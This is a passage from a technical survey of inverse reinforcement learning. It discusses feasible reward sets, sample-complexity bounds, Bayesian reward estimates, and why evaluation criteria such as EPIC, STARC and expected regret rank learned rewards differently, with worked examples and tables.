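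### Returning the whole set

An algorithm can return the whole feasible reward set instead of choosing one reward. It estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy, then returns every reward under which the estimated policy is optimal in the estimated environment.

Papers define the set in two ways. Older ones require the expert's policy to be optimal from every state. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) requires only that the policy earn the highest possible return from the starting states. The weaker requirement suits recorded data better. If the robot always starts in B and walks straight to the charger, the recordings don't show what it would do in A, which the older definition depends on.

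Scoring a set requires a distance between sets. Most of this literature uses the Hausdorff distance, which builds on a distance $d$ between single rewards:

$$\mathcal H_d(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\left\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\,\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\right\}.$$

The left-hand term is the largest distance from any reward in the true set to the estimated set. The right-hand term is the largest distance from any estimated reward to the true set. Suppose an expert chooses the first of two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1. The true set contains every reward that values the first action at least as highly as the second. An algorithm that returns only the all-zero reward gets a distance of 1, because the reward $(1,-1)$ is in the true set and is 1 away from zero. An algorithm that returns every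 possible reward also gets a distance of 1, because $(-1,1)$ is 1 away from the true set. So the measure penalises both returning every reward and returning only a reward that fits because the actions tie, which scores for single rewards often fail to do.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares three choices of $d$, for tasks that last $H$ steps:

- the largest difference between the two rewards at any state, action and step;
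- the largest difference between their optimal Q-values;
- the largest true value lost, from any state, by any policy that is optimal for the estimated reward.

If two rewards are close, their optimal Q-values are also close, and planning with one reward instead of the other loses little value. Both bounds grow in proportion to $H$. For example, if the rewards never differ by more than 0.1 over 20 steps, their optimal Q-values differ by at most 2, and the loss is at most 4. The reverse does not hold for single rewards, since shaping can change a reward a lot without losing any value.

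The guarantee is expensive. With rewards between −1 and 1, $S$ states, $A$ actions, a target distance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the paper proves that any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right)$$

samples on some problem, if the dynamics can change from step to step. With the paper's constants, a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps requires about 6.8 million samples for a distance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1/32. This is for a learner who can sample any state and action at will and already knows the expert's policy, so the whole cost comes from learning the dynamics. Sampling every state and action equally often matches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so cleverer exploration can't help much in the worst case.

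Even a Hausdorff distance of zero guarantees only that some reward in the estimated set is close to the true one. It doesn't identify that reward, so anyone who wants to train a robot still has to pick one from the set.

### Pairing the rewards

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, address part of this problem by giving every reward in the set a label. Choose a value $V_h(s)$ for each state and step, and a non-negative penalty $A_h(s,a)$ for each action. Then the reward

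$$r_h(s,a)=-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s]+V_h(s)-\mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s')]$$

makes the expert optimal, and every feasible reward has this form. Setting $V$ and $A$ to zero gives the all-zero reward.

The true dynamics and policy turn each label $(V,A)$ into a reward $r_{V,A}$, and the estimated ones turn the same label into $\hat r_{V,A}$. Zhao and colleagues compare the two and take the worst case over all labels:

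$$D^\pi=\sup_{V,A}\ \max_h\ \mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi}\left|V_h^\pi(s_h;r_{V,A})-V_h^\pi(s_h;\hat r_{V,A})\right|.$$

Here $V_h^\pi(s;r)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ from step $h$ onwards under reward $r$. If both measures use the same distance between single rewards, $D^\pi$ is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance, because it compares each reward with the one that has the same label instead of the nearest one. If $D^\pi$ is small, then whatever rule the user applies to select a label, the resulting reward is close, on the states $\pi$ visits, to the one the rule would have given with perfect knowledge.

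Closeness along one route isn't enough for planning, as the corridor reward that adds 0.95 for ending in A showed. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a condition, that the estimated reward must not exceed the true one anywhere. Suppose $\pi$ is optimal for $r$, the two rewards give it values within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon'$ of optimal for $\hat r$. Then

$$V^{\hat\pi}(r)\ \ge\ V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(\hat r)-\varepsilon'\ \ge\ V^{\pi}(r)-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'.$$

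Only the left-hand inequality, which uses the new condition, fails for the bonus in A. To satisfy the condition with high probability, their algorithm subtracts a penalty wherever it has too few transitions.

If the feasible rewards are suitably bounded, the algorithm can use recordings of the expert alone to make $D^\pi$ small under the expert's own policy, and needs roughly $H^3S^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. To make $D^\pi$ small under every policy at once, it must explore the environment, which takes roughly $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in this sense, not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning.

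The labels still don't show which $(V,A)$ belongs to the expert, so someone who picks the wrong label gets an accurate estimate of a reward that isn't the expert's.

### Grading any reward by its fit

All of these sample sizes grow with the number of states, which rules the methods out for large problems. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that, to learn the feasible set, the number of expert samples must grow in proportion to the number of states, even when the dynamics and rewards are linear in a few known features and the learner can ask a deterministic expert for its action in any state. This requirement disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy.

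They propose grading rewards individually. Write $J^*(r)$ for the best achievable return under reward $r$ and $J^{\pi_E}(r)$ for the expert's return under it. The *non-compatibility* of $r$ is

$$\bar C(r)=J^*(r)-J^{\pi_E}(r),$$

the return the expert would be giving up if $r$ were its reward. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a score of zero.

Their example is a person who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and bad vegetable soup at −1, and who therefore always eats the muffin:

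| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | In the feasible set? | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | No | 0.01 |
| Loves soup, hates the rest | −1 | −1 | 1 | No | 2 |
| Slightly prefers soup, hates cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | No | 0.01 |

The feasible set treats the last three rewards alike, although one of them, the "slightly prefers cake" reward, is almost right. Non-compatibility separates that reward from the one for someone who loves soup and hates everything else. But it can't separate the "slightly prefers cake" reward from the one in the bottom row, which is badly wrong about both cake and soup. The person never chose either, so the data contain no information about how the two compare. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their score has the same limits as the feasible set here.

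The score needs much less data because it depends on only two numbers per candidate reward. The expert's return is estimated by averaging over demonstrations, and the error of that average shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of states. If returns lie between −20 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) shows that about 3,000 demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's return under one given reward to within 1, with 95% confidence. Recovering the whole set of rewards that fit requires knowing the expert's action in every state.

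Finding the other number, the best achievable return, is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. In the linear setting with $d$ features, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $H^3d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors. It then accepts or rejects each candidate reward by comparing its estimated score with a threshold. If the threshold equals the estimation error $\varepsilon$, with high probability the algorithm accepts every feasible reward and no reward whose true score is above $2\varepsilon$. The paper includes no experiments.

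Non-compatibility is the same quantity as the reversed gap discussed under expected value difference, so it also favours small rewards and gives the all-zero reward a perfect score of zero. A low score is evidence that a reward is consistent with the expert's choices, but not that the reward is safe to plan with.

A threshold above zero also allows for imperfect experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* sets a limit on how suboptimal each demonstrator may be, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. In one version of its portal maps, each demonstrator knew about only one of the 20 portals. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the gap for truly optimal behaviour under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method that fitted all the data at once, the gap fell only from 0.564 to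 0.550. These comparisons are informative only because the selection rule excludes constant rewards, which would have scored a perfect zero.

In a language-model experiment with five demonstrators, each able to use one of five arithmetic tools, the paper measured how often the learned model scored a correct response above a nearly correct one. It used this measure instead of the gap partly because the gap depends on the scale of the reward. The feasible-set method averaged 70% and the maximum entropy method 32%, while a constant reward would get 50%.

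### Averaging over the candidates

A Bayesian algorithm returns a probability for every reward. It multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, then rescales the results to get the posterior. It still needs a single policy to act, and Ramachandran and Amir showed that the best choice is to plan with the reward averaged over the posterior.

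The proof takes a few lines. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value of the policy is then linear in the reward:

$$V^\pi(R)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The expected policy loss, averaged over the posterior, is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*(R)-V^\pi(R)\right]=\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*(R)\right]-V^\pi(\mathbb{E}[R]),$$

because the expectation of a linear function is the function of the expectation. The policy affects only the last term. The loss is therefore smallest when $\pi$ maximises $V^\pi(\mathbb{E}[R])$, which makes it an optimal policy for the mean reward.

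Maximizing the mean reward can lead an agent to choose an action that is probably not the best one. Suppose the posterior gives a 60% chance that two actions are worth 1 and 0, and a 40% chance that they are worth 0 and 3. Their mean rewards are 0.6 and 1.2, so the agent takes the second action, with an expected loss of 0.6. Under the most probable reward, it would take the first action, with an expected loss of 1.2.

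Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the posterior mean because it also averages over infinitely many rewards that contradict the demonstrations, so it can contradict them too. They recommend the most probable reward instead, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Their example is a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the start. Moving right is optimal everywhere, and the data show this action in every state. The learner knows the three middle rewards and has to infer the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. The policy for the posterior mean nevertheless chooses the return action in the leftmost state, which contradicts the data. With a uniform prior, it makes this mistake in the two leftmost states.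 The policy for the MAP reward is correct in both cases.

The version with an informative prior is weaker evidence for the MAP estimate than it appears to be. Choi and Kim centred normal distributions with a variance of 1 on the true values, 0.1 and 1, and describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward. But restricting the rewards to between 0 and 1 moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Only the peak of the prior stays at the true values, which favours the MAP estimate. The uniform-prior version doesn't have this flaw.

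The example doesn't contradict the theorem either. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a convex set, and the average of points in a convex set stays inside it. If the model assumed that the expert never errs, the posterior would cover only this set, and the mean would agree with the data. The mean falls outside the set because the assumed model allows for mistakes, so the posterior also gives some probability to rewards under which the expert chose badly. The expert in the example made no mistakes, so the problem is that the model of the expert was too noisy, which affects the mean more than the peak.

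Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on gridworlds, using 10 demonstrations of 50 steps. These are the results for a 24 by 24 grid, averaged over 10 sets of demonstrations:

| Estimate and prior | Error in 36 weights | Value lost | Error in 144 weights | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, uniform | 3.27 | 1.38 | 5.67 | 0.80 |
| MAP, uniform | 4.45 | 0.13 | 8.46 | 0.57 |
| Mean, true prior | 0.86 | 2.21 | 1.36 | 0.54 |
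| MAP, true prior | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 0.45 |

The MAP reward lost less value than the posterior mean in seven of eight such comparisons, including one on a 32 by 32 grid. With the true prior, the correct model of the expert and exact computation, no estimate could beat the posterior mean on average. The mean probably did worse here because the simulated expert didn't match the assumed noise, and because the random sampling that approximates the mean is slow in high dimensions. Both problems arise in practice, so the MAP estimate may well be the better choice even though the theorem is correct.

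With a uniform prior, the MAP rewards were further from the true rewards than the posterior means were in every case, even where the MAP rewards produced much better behaviour. The choice of estimate could therefore reasonably depend on whether the goal is to learn the reward or to get a good policy.

A posterior still needs a tie-breaking rule. If two rewards differ only by shaping, the demonstrations are equally probable under both, so their relative probability is the same as it was in the prior. The prior therefore plays the same role as the anchor action in the economists' approach. It is at least an explicit assumption, and the width of the posterior shows how much remains undecided. An experimenter can test that width by drawing many true rewards from the prior and checking whether the algorithm's 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time.

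### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

All four approaches assume a particular link between the expert's reward and its behaviour. Skalse and Abate study what happens to the learned reward when that assumption is wrong.

Some mistakes about how the expert chooses actions do little harm. A soft-optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to $\alpha$, so an analyst who assumes twice the correct $\alpha$ recovers twice the correct reward, apart from shaping, and the ranking of policies is unaffected. In another common model, an action's probability rises with its ordinary optimal Q-value. An analyst who fits this model exactly gets a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the expert's most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones, even if the frequencies follow some other rule. This is because the fitted Q-values must reproduce the observed frequencies,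 so the most frequent actions get the highest Q-values.

In general, though, they show that limiting the error in the predicted policy, however strictly, doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. They measure the error in the reward with a distance that ignores shaping and scale, and the result holds for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. For example, in a one-off choice with $\alpha=1$, an expert who values two options at 0.01 and 0 picks the better one 50.25% of the time. If the model is wrong by half a percentage point, the analyst may conclude that the expert prefers the other option. Once scale is ignored, the inferred reward is then the exact opposite of the true one.

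The theorem can matter for behaviour, even though the loss from the mistake is only 0.01 in this example. Behaviour can also be nearly random because the expert's actions have little effect, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's two-state example. The reversed reward can then do serious damage wherever actions matter.

A small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can be just as harmful, because shaping is harmless only when it uses the right ones. Suppose the corridor robot's discount factor is 0.91 and the analyst assumes 0.9. The algorithm may return the charger reward shaped with a potential of −1,000 in A and zero elsewhere. At 0.9, this reward fits perfectly. Waiting in A gives 100 a step, worth 1,000 in total, and walking to the charger is worth 1,009. At the robot's real discount factor, waiting is worth 1,111 and walking only 1,010, so staying in A forever is optimal under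 the same reward.

The theorem covers the worst reward that fits, and a potential of −1,000 is an extreme choice. Choosing small rewards, for example by least squares, would avoid that potential as long as the expert sometimes visits A. So the practical effect of a slightly wrong model depends partly on the rule for choosing among the rewards that fit.

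## Why the criteria disagree

Two criteria can rank the same learned rewards in opposite orders, even when both are applied correctly and compare the rewards with the same true reward. This can happen in a task with only one decision.

### Five rewards on one small task

An agent starts in state S and chooses one of three actions. L leads to X, R leads to Y and U leads to W. The agent collects the reward of the state it reaches, and the episode ends. There is no discounting. The true reward is 2 in X, 1 in Y, and 0 in W and S, so the best action is L, with a return of 2.

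A reward table for this task has six entries, one for each action in S and one for the final step in each end state. In that order, the true reward is (0, 0, 0, 2, 1, 0). Suppose five IRL algorithms return these rewards:

- The true reward times ten.
- An "advantage" reward, which gives 0 for L, −1 for R and −2 for U, and zero in the end states. Each number is the return that the action gives up compared with the best one.
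- The true reward with Y and W exchanged, so that Y is worth 0 and W is worth 1.
- The true reward with Y raised to 2.1.
- Zero everywhere, with the agent choosing at random among tied actions.

Two test environments change the dynamics. In the "swapped" test, L leads to W and U leads to X. In the "blocked" test, L is unavailable, so the best possible return is 1.

| Learned reward | Distance | Correlation | Log probability | Regret, training | Regret, swapped | Regret, blocked |
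|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward times ten | 20.1 | 1 | −4.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 3.16 | 0.43 | −0.83 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y and W exchanged | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y raised to 2.1 | 1.10 | 0.91 | −0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All zero | 2.24 | undefined | −1.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Distance is the square root of the summed squared errors over the six entries, and correlation is the Pearson correlation over the same entries. The log probability is averaged over the choices of a soft-optimal expert with $\alpha=1$, who takes L 67% of the time, R 24% and U 9%. The regrets come from exact planning.

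Ranking by distance puts the raised reward first, although its training regret is as high as that of the all-zero reward. It puts the true reward times ten last, although optimizing that reward never loses any true reward. Distance adds up the sizes of the errors, whereas regret depends on whether they change the choice of action. An error of 1.1 in Y is small, but it changes the choice because it is just larger than the gap of 1 between X and Y.

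Correlation fixes the scale problem but is lowest for the advantage reward, which is the true reward shaped with potentials of 2 in S and X, 1 in Y and 0 in W. The shaping moves all the reward from the end states to the choices in S, so the two rewards correlate only weakly, even though the same behaviour is best under both in training.

In the swapped test, the advantage reward goes from a perfect score to the worst one. It assigns numbers to actions, so the agent still takes L, ends up in W and does worse than an agent choosing at random. The exchanged reward assigns numbers to states, so it leads the agent to X by the new route.

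The blocked test reverses the ranking of the exchanged and raised rewards. The exchanged reward was a false positive in training, because its mistake about Y and W matters only when X is out of reach. The raised reward is wrong about how Y compares with X, which does no harm when X is out of reach. These regrets are all exact, so more data or longer training would not settle which reward is better.

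Log probabilities rank the rewards in yet another order. The true reward times ten comes last because it implies that the expert is far more consistent than it is. The advantage reward scores −0.83, the same as the true reward would.

### What one perfect score implies

Some criteria imply others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) orders the objects computed from a reward by how much information they keep. In a fixed environment, the reward determines the soft Q-values, these determine the soft-optimal policy, and that policy determines the set of optimal policies. Two rewards that agree on one object in this chain therefore agree on all later ones, but may differ on earlier ones.

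The table below applies this to perfect scores. "Zero regret" means that every optimal policy for the learned reward is also optimal for the true one.

| Perfect score on | Implies perfect score on | Holds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance that ignores only scale and shaping, all transitions covered | Regret in every environment | Yes | Shaping changes every policy's return from a given start equally |
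| Regret in every environment | The same distance | No | The example with two next states, below |
| Ranking of all policies in training | Training regret | Yes | The top of the ranking is the same |
| Training regret | Ranking of all policies in training | No | Y and W exchanged |
| Match with a soft-optimal expert's action probabilities | Ranking of all policies in training | Yes, if $\alpha$ and the dynamics are right | The remaining ambiguity does not affect the ranking |
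| Ranking of all policies in training | The same match | No | True reward times ten |
| Training regret | Test regret | No | Advantage reward, swapped test |
| Test regret | Training regret | No | Y raised, blocked test |

The failure in the second row is the least obvious. Skalse and Abate give a pair of rewards that are zero except when the agent takes action $a_1$ in state $s_1$. One reward is 1 if the agent then stays in $s_1$ and 0.5 if it moves to $s_2$, and the other reverses these amounts. Whatever the dynamics, taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ earns between 0.5 and 1 on average under both rewards, and nothing else earns anything. Both rewards therefore rank policies by how often they take that action, with later times counting for less. Their optimal policies agree in every environment, but no combination of scaling and shaping turns one reward into the other, so a distance that ignores only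 those changes is above zero.

Transfer can fail much more severely than in the swapped test if the reward depends on the next state. An algorithm can then redistribute reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward in the original environment. In the paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues prove that this redistribution can produce any average reward in a new environment, for every state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

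The proof solves two linear equations. Suppose an action leads to either of two states, with equal probability in training and with probabilities of 60% and 40% in the test environment, and the true reward is 1 for both states. Rewards of −504 and 506 still average 1 in training, but they average −100 in the test environment. Both reward functions give identical Q-values, policies and expert choices in training, so no score based on these can distinguish them. An algorithm that favours small rewards would not return such extreme values, and an algorithm whose reward depends only on the state and action cannot represent them. The theorem describes the worst case the data allow, which is much worse than the usual result.

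These implications concern perfect scores, and nearly perfect ones need more care. A small raw distance limits the value lost, but the distance has to be judged against how much value is at stake. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a reward and its negative can be made arbitrarily close by scaling both down. If the true reward in the example is a hundredth of its usual size and the learned reward is its negative, their distance is only 0.045, but the agent goes to W and loses 0.02, which is everything it could have earned.

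### From a distance to a bound on regret

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound for EPIC distance. If $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the learned reward $\hat R$, then

$$G_R(\pi^*) - G_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The number $K$ depends on coverage. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution includes it. With uniform coverage, where $\|R\|_2$ can be read as the root-mean-square size of the reward, each factor has a simple source:

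1. EPIC adds three averages of the reward to the reward itself, so the converted reward is at most four times as large as the original.
2. EPIC distance is half the distance between the converted rewards after scaling each to size 1. If the learned reward is instead scaled to the size of the true one, the gap between them is at most $2\times4\,\|R\|_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$.
3. On the transitions that a policy makes at one time step, the average gap is at most $K$ times larger. Adding up all discounted steps contributes $1/(1-\gamma)$.
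4. The learned reward can underrate $\pi^*$ by this amount and overrate $\hat\pi$ by the same amount, which doubles the total and gives the 16.

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 combinations of state, action and next state, so uniform coverage guarantees only that $K$ is at most 400. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $K=400$, the bound on regret is the distance multiplied by $16\times400\times10=64{,}000$ and by the size of the reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 20, so for a reward of size 1 the bound is informative only at distances below about 0.0003. The most accurate learned reward in PointMaze had a distance of at least 0.026.

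Better coverage can lower the multiplier only so far. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an optimal route through five different transitions makes each of them with probability 1 at its own time step. No distribution can give all five a probability above 20%, so $K$ is at least 5 and the multiplier is at least 800. Choosing such a distribution also requires knowing both optimal policies in advance. The bound guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in untested environments, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the value lost at a distance of 0.05.

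In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object to the factor $\|R\|_2$ because a reward can be large even when an agent has little to gain or lose, for example if its largest values are on impossible transitions. They prefer to compare regret with the range of achievable returns, and prove that EPIC gives no bound on regret relative to that range for any dynamics.

A bound in the other direction would guarantee that a large distance means a large regret, but no distance that ignores the dynamics can provide one. Suppose another test environment sends all three actions to Y. Every policy then earns exactly 1, so regret is zero for every learned reward, including the true reward with its sign reversed. Any distance that ignores the dynamics and separates these two rewards is as large in this environment as in any other. Gleave and colleagues make the same point with an environment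 that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. Their example requires a true reward that does not depend on the action, but one such reward is enough to rule out a general lower bound.

STARC avoids this obstacle by fixing the dynamics first. One version subtracts the value function $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy $\pi$, such as random choice:

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)\right].$$

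This removes shaping and redistribution together. STARC then scales each converted reward to size 1 and measures the distance between them. In the example, random choice has a value of 1 in S, so the true reward becomes 1 for L, 0 for R and −1 for U, with zero in the end states. Applying the same steps to the five learned rewards, and halving the final distance so that it runs from 0 to 1, gives:

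| Learned reward | STARC distance, training | Swapped | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward times ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y and W exchanged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y raised to 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| All zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The distances now reflect the harmless scaling and shaping in training, and the complete failure of the advantage reward in the swapped test. But in training, the exchanged reward is still further from the truth than the raised one, although the exchanged reward has a regret of 0 and the raised one has a regret of 1. This is because STARC takes into account every pair of policies, not just the optimal ones. An agent that goes to X half the time and Y half the time has a true return of 1.5 and a return of 1 under the exchanged reward. Always going to W also gives a return of 1 under that reward, but a true return of 0. An agent could therefore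 lose 1.5 in true return without any drop in its return under the exchanged reward. For the raised reward, the largest loss of this kind is about 1.05.

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues prove that this worst-case loss, as a share of the range of returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. In their geometric explanation, each policy corresponds to a point that records how often it makes each transition, and its return is the dot product of that point with the reward. The loss depends on the angle between the two rewards after discarding the directions in which policies cannot differ. They conclude that no other measure should be able to improve on STARC substantially.

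This conclusion holds only up to those constants. The exchanged and all-zero rewards are both 0.5 from the truth, but their worst-case losses are 1.5 and 2. Two valid STARC measures can also rank the same rewards differently. The choice of measure mattered in the paper's experiment, which compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, using 223 measures. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC measure that used the same norm. Another norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while a poor choice reduced the EPIC correlation to 0.052. The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, and random rewards may not contain the kinds of error that IRL algorithms make.

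Sampling also adds error in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, so the ranking was still correct.

### Four choices behind every score

Each criterion must specify which policies to consider, under which dynamics, on which transitions, and which differences to ignore. Most of the disagreements in the example arise because the criteria specify these things differently.

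| Score | Policies | Dynamics | Transitions that count | Differences ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value difference | The best one for the learned reward | Training | Those that decide which policy is best | Any that leave its true value unchanged |
| Return after retraining | Whichever one training finds | Training or test | Those the agent tries | Any that do not affect training |
| Probability of the expert's actions | Soft-optimal | Where the expert acted | Those that affect its choices in states it visited | Shaping and redistribution |
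| Raw distance | None | None | Coverage distribution | None |
| EPIC | None | None | Coverage distribution and the added averages | Scale and shaping |
| STARC | Every pair | One chosen environment | All possible ones | Scale, shaping and redistribution |

A policy that optimises the learned reward favours outcomes whose learned reward is too high, so errors of the same size can have very different effects. Lowering Y's reward by 1.1 instead of raising it leaves the learned reward equally far from the true one, but in training the agent still goes to X and loses no true reward.

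*FOUNDER* (2025), which turns task prompts into rewards for simulated robots, makes the same argument for its own evaluation. Its reward had perfect precision: all the behaviour it classed as high-reward was correctly classed. A competing method had better recall, the share of good behaviour that it recognised. *FOUNDER* argues that precision matters far more, because a policy can exploit a reward that rates bad behaviour as good. Squared error and correlation treat overrating and underrating alike. However, underrating an option is harmless only while a better one is available. In the blocked test, the reward with Y lowered to −0.1 sends the agent to W, at a loss of 1.

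The criteria disagree partly because they treat environment dynamics differently. A score measured in one environment applies only to that environment. STARC distances can use the dynamics of the deployment environment, which makes sense if they are known. EPIC aims to cover any dynamics, so it also responds to differences between rewards that will never matter in deployment. Disentangled rewards are meant to remove the need to choose between these approaches, but they do so only under strong assumptions.

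*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* illustrates how many impossible moves EPIC's averages can include. On a 10 by 10 grid, jumps between any two cells give at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that steps only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400. A learned reward was not trained on the impossible transitions, so its values there may be arbitrary. The paper proposes a distance with extra averaging terms, designed to tolerate missing transitions.

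*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) restricts the comparison to transitions that are approximately realistic. Its measure, DARD, reflected similarity better than EPIC did in simulations of navigation and a robot arm. The restriction is sensible when the physics will stay the same, but risky when a currently impossible move may become possible. Skalse and colleagues show in *STARC* that DARD doesn't fully exclude impossible transitions. In a ring of three states, two rewards that agree on every possible move can still have a positive DARD distance. But coverage that is too narrow misses errors like the one in Mirage.

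Whether scale counts as an error depends on what the reward is for. *DIML* (2026), which infers the incentives behind the behaviour of several interacting agents, scores only what its behavioural model can identify. It takes random pairs of actions and compares the true difference in payoff with the inferred one. If each of the three routes in the example counts as a single choice, the advantage reward has an error of 0 and the true reward multiplied by ten has an error of 108. These scores are reasonable if the goal is to predict how often an agent makes mistakes, but useless for planning.

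A learned reward can also differ from the true reward because it captures a particular style of behavior. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned separate rewards for different ways of performing a task. In Reacher, the true reward depends on the fingertip's distance from the target and not on the arm's configuration. Each separate reward also captured a preferred configuration, so its EPIC distance from the true reward was high. Taking the highest of the separate rewards in each situation reduced the distance. A high distance for one of these rewards is therefore partly a sign that it captured the intended style.

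### Matching the score to the use

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) make the reward's intended use part of the problem definition. Each use has its own set of possible outputs and its own loss. For imitation, the output is a policy and the loss is the difference between its return and the expert's. For planning in a new environment, the loss is the regret there. For measuring how strongly someone prefers one trajectory to another, the output is a single number and the loss is its error. They suggest using a distance between rewards when the reward itself is the goal, for instance because nobody knows yet how it will be used.

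They then choose the output with the smallest worst-case loss over all rewards that fit the data. The size of that loss measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use. Suppose an observer of the small task sees an optimal expert take L and knows only that rewards in the end states lie between 0 and 1. The worst-case loss for planning in the training environment is zero, because taking L is optimal under every reward that fits. The same observation doesn't help with planning in the blocked test. Either remaining action could lose 1, so the agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss by choosing between them with equal probability, which limits that loss to 0.5. The agent with the all-zero reward behaves the same way, which is why that reward beats the exchanged one in the blocked test.

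Lazzati and Metelli's experiment concerns a simulated person, Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. The task was to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fitted the feedback gave answers between −0.62 and 1.02. The midpoint, 0.20, can be wrong by at most 0.82, while the answer from an arbitrary fitting reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The interval includes zero, so the feedback did not determine which policy Alice prefers. A single learned reward would have given a definite answer without showing this uncertainty.

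For the uses that come up most often in IRL papers, suitable scores are:

| Use | Suitable score | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert in the same environment | True return of the policy that will be used | Whether the reward can be used again |
| Training new agents in the same environment | Regret of policies trained afresh, with a control run | Any change in dynamics |
| Planning after the environment changes | Worst regret over plausible test environments | Changes that nobody tested |
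| Predicting the expert | Probability of new choices, preferably in a changed environment | Preferences that those choices do not reveal |
| Describing the expert's preferences | Distance after removing what the data cannot determine | Which of the equivalent rewards the expert has |
| Discarding bad rewards before training | Distance without shaping, or a ranking of trajectories | Errors outside the data |

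Scoring behaviour makes sense because a reward usually matters through what agents do with it. Multiplying the true reward by ten changes its raw distance from the original but not the optimal policy, which supports Arora and Doshi's objection to raw distance. Results on rewards written by language models point the same way. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, repeated revision didn't bring the rewards any closer to the benchmark's own. Distance and policy scores were only weakly correlated overall, though correlations on individual tasks ranged from -0.4 to 0.4. Anyone choosing between those rewards to get a working robot would do better to train a policy on each than to compare distances.

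Some of the reasons for scoring the reward directly are practical. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) studies long tasks with continuous states, where training any policy takes a lot of resources and finding an optimal one is intractable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* adds that training may be unsafe in settings such as healthcare. It also uses reward distances to identify which agent produced a set of demonstrations. It does this without training a policy, by finding the most similar rewards among those learned from known agents.

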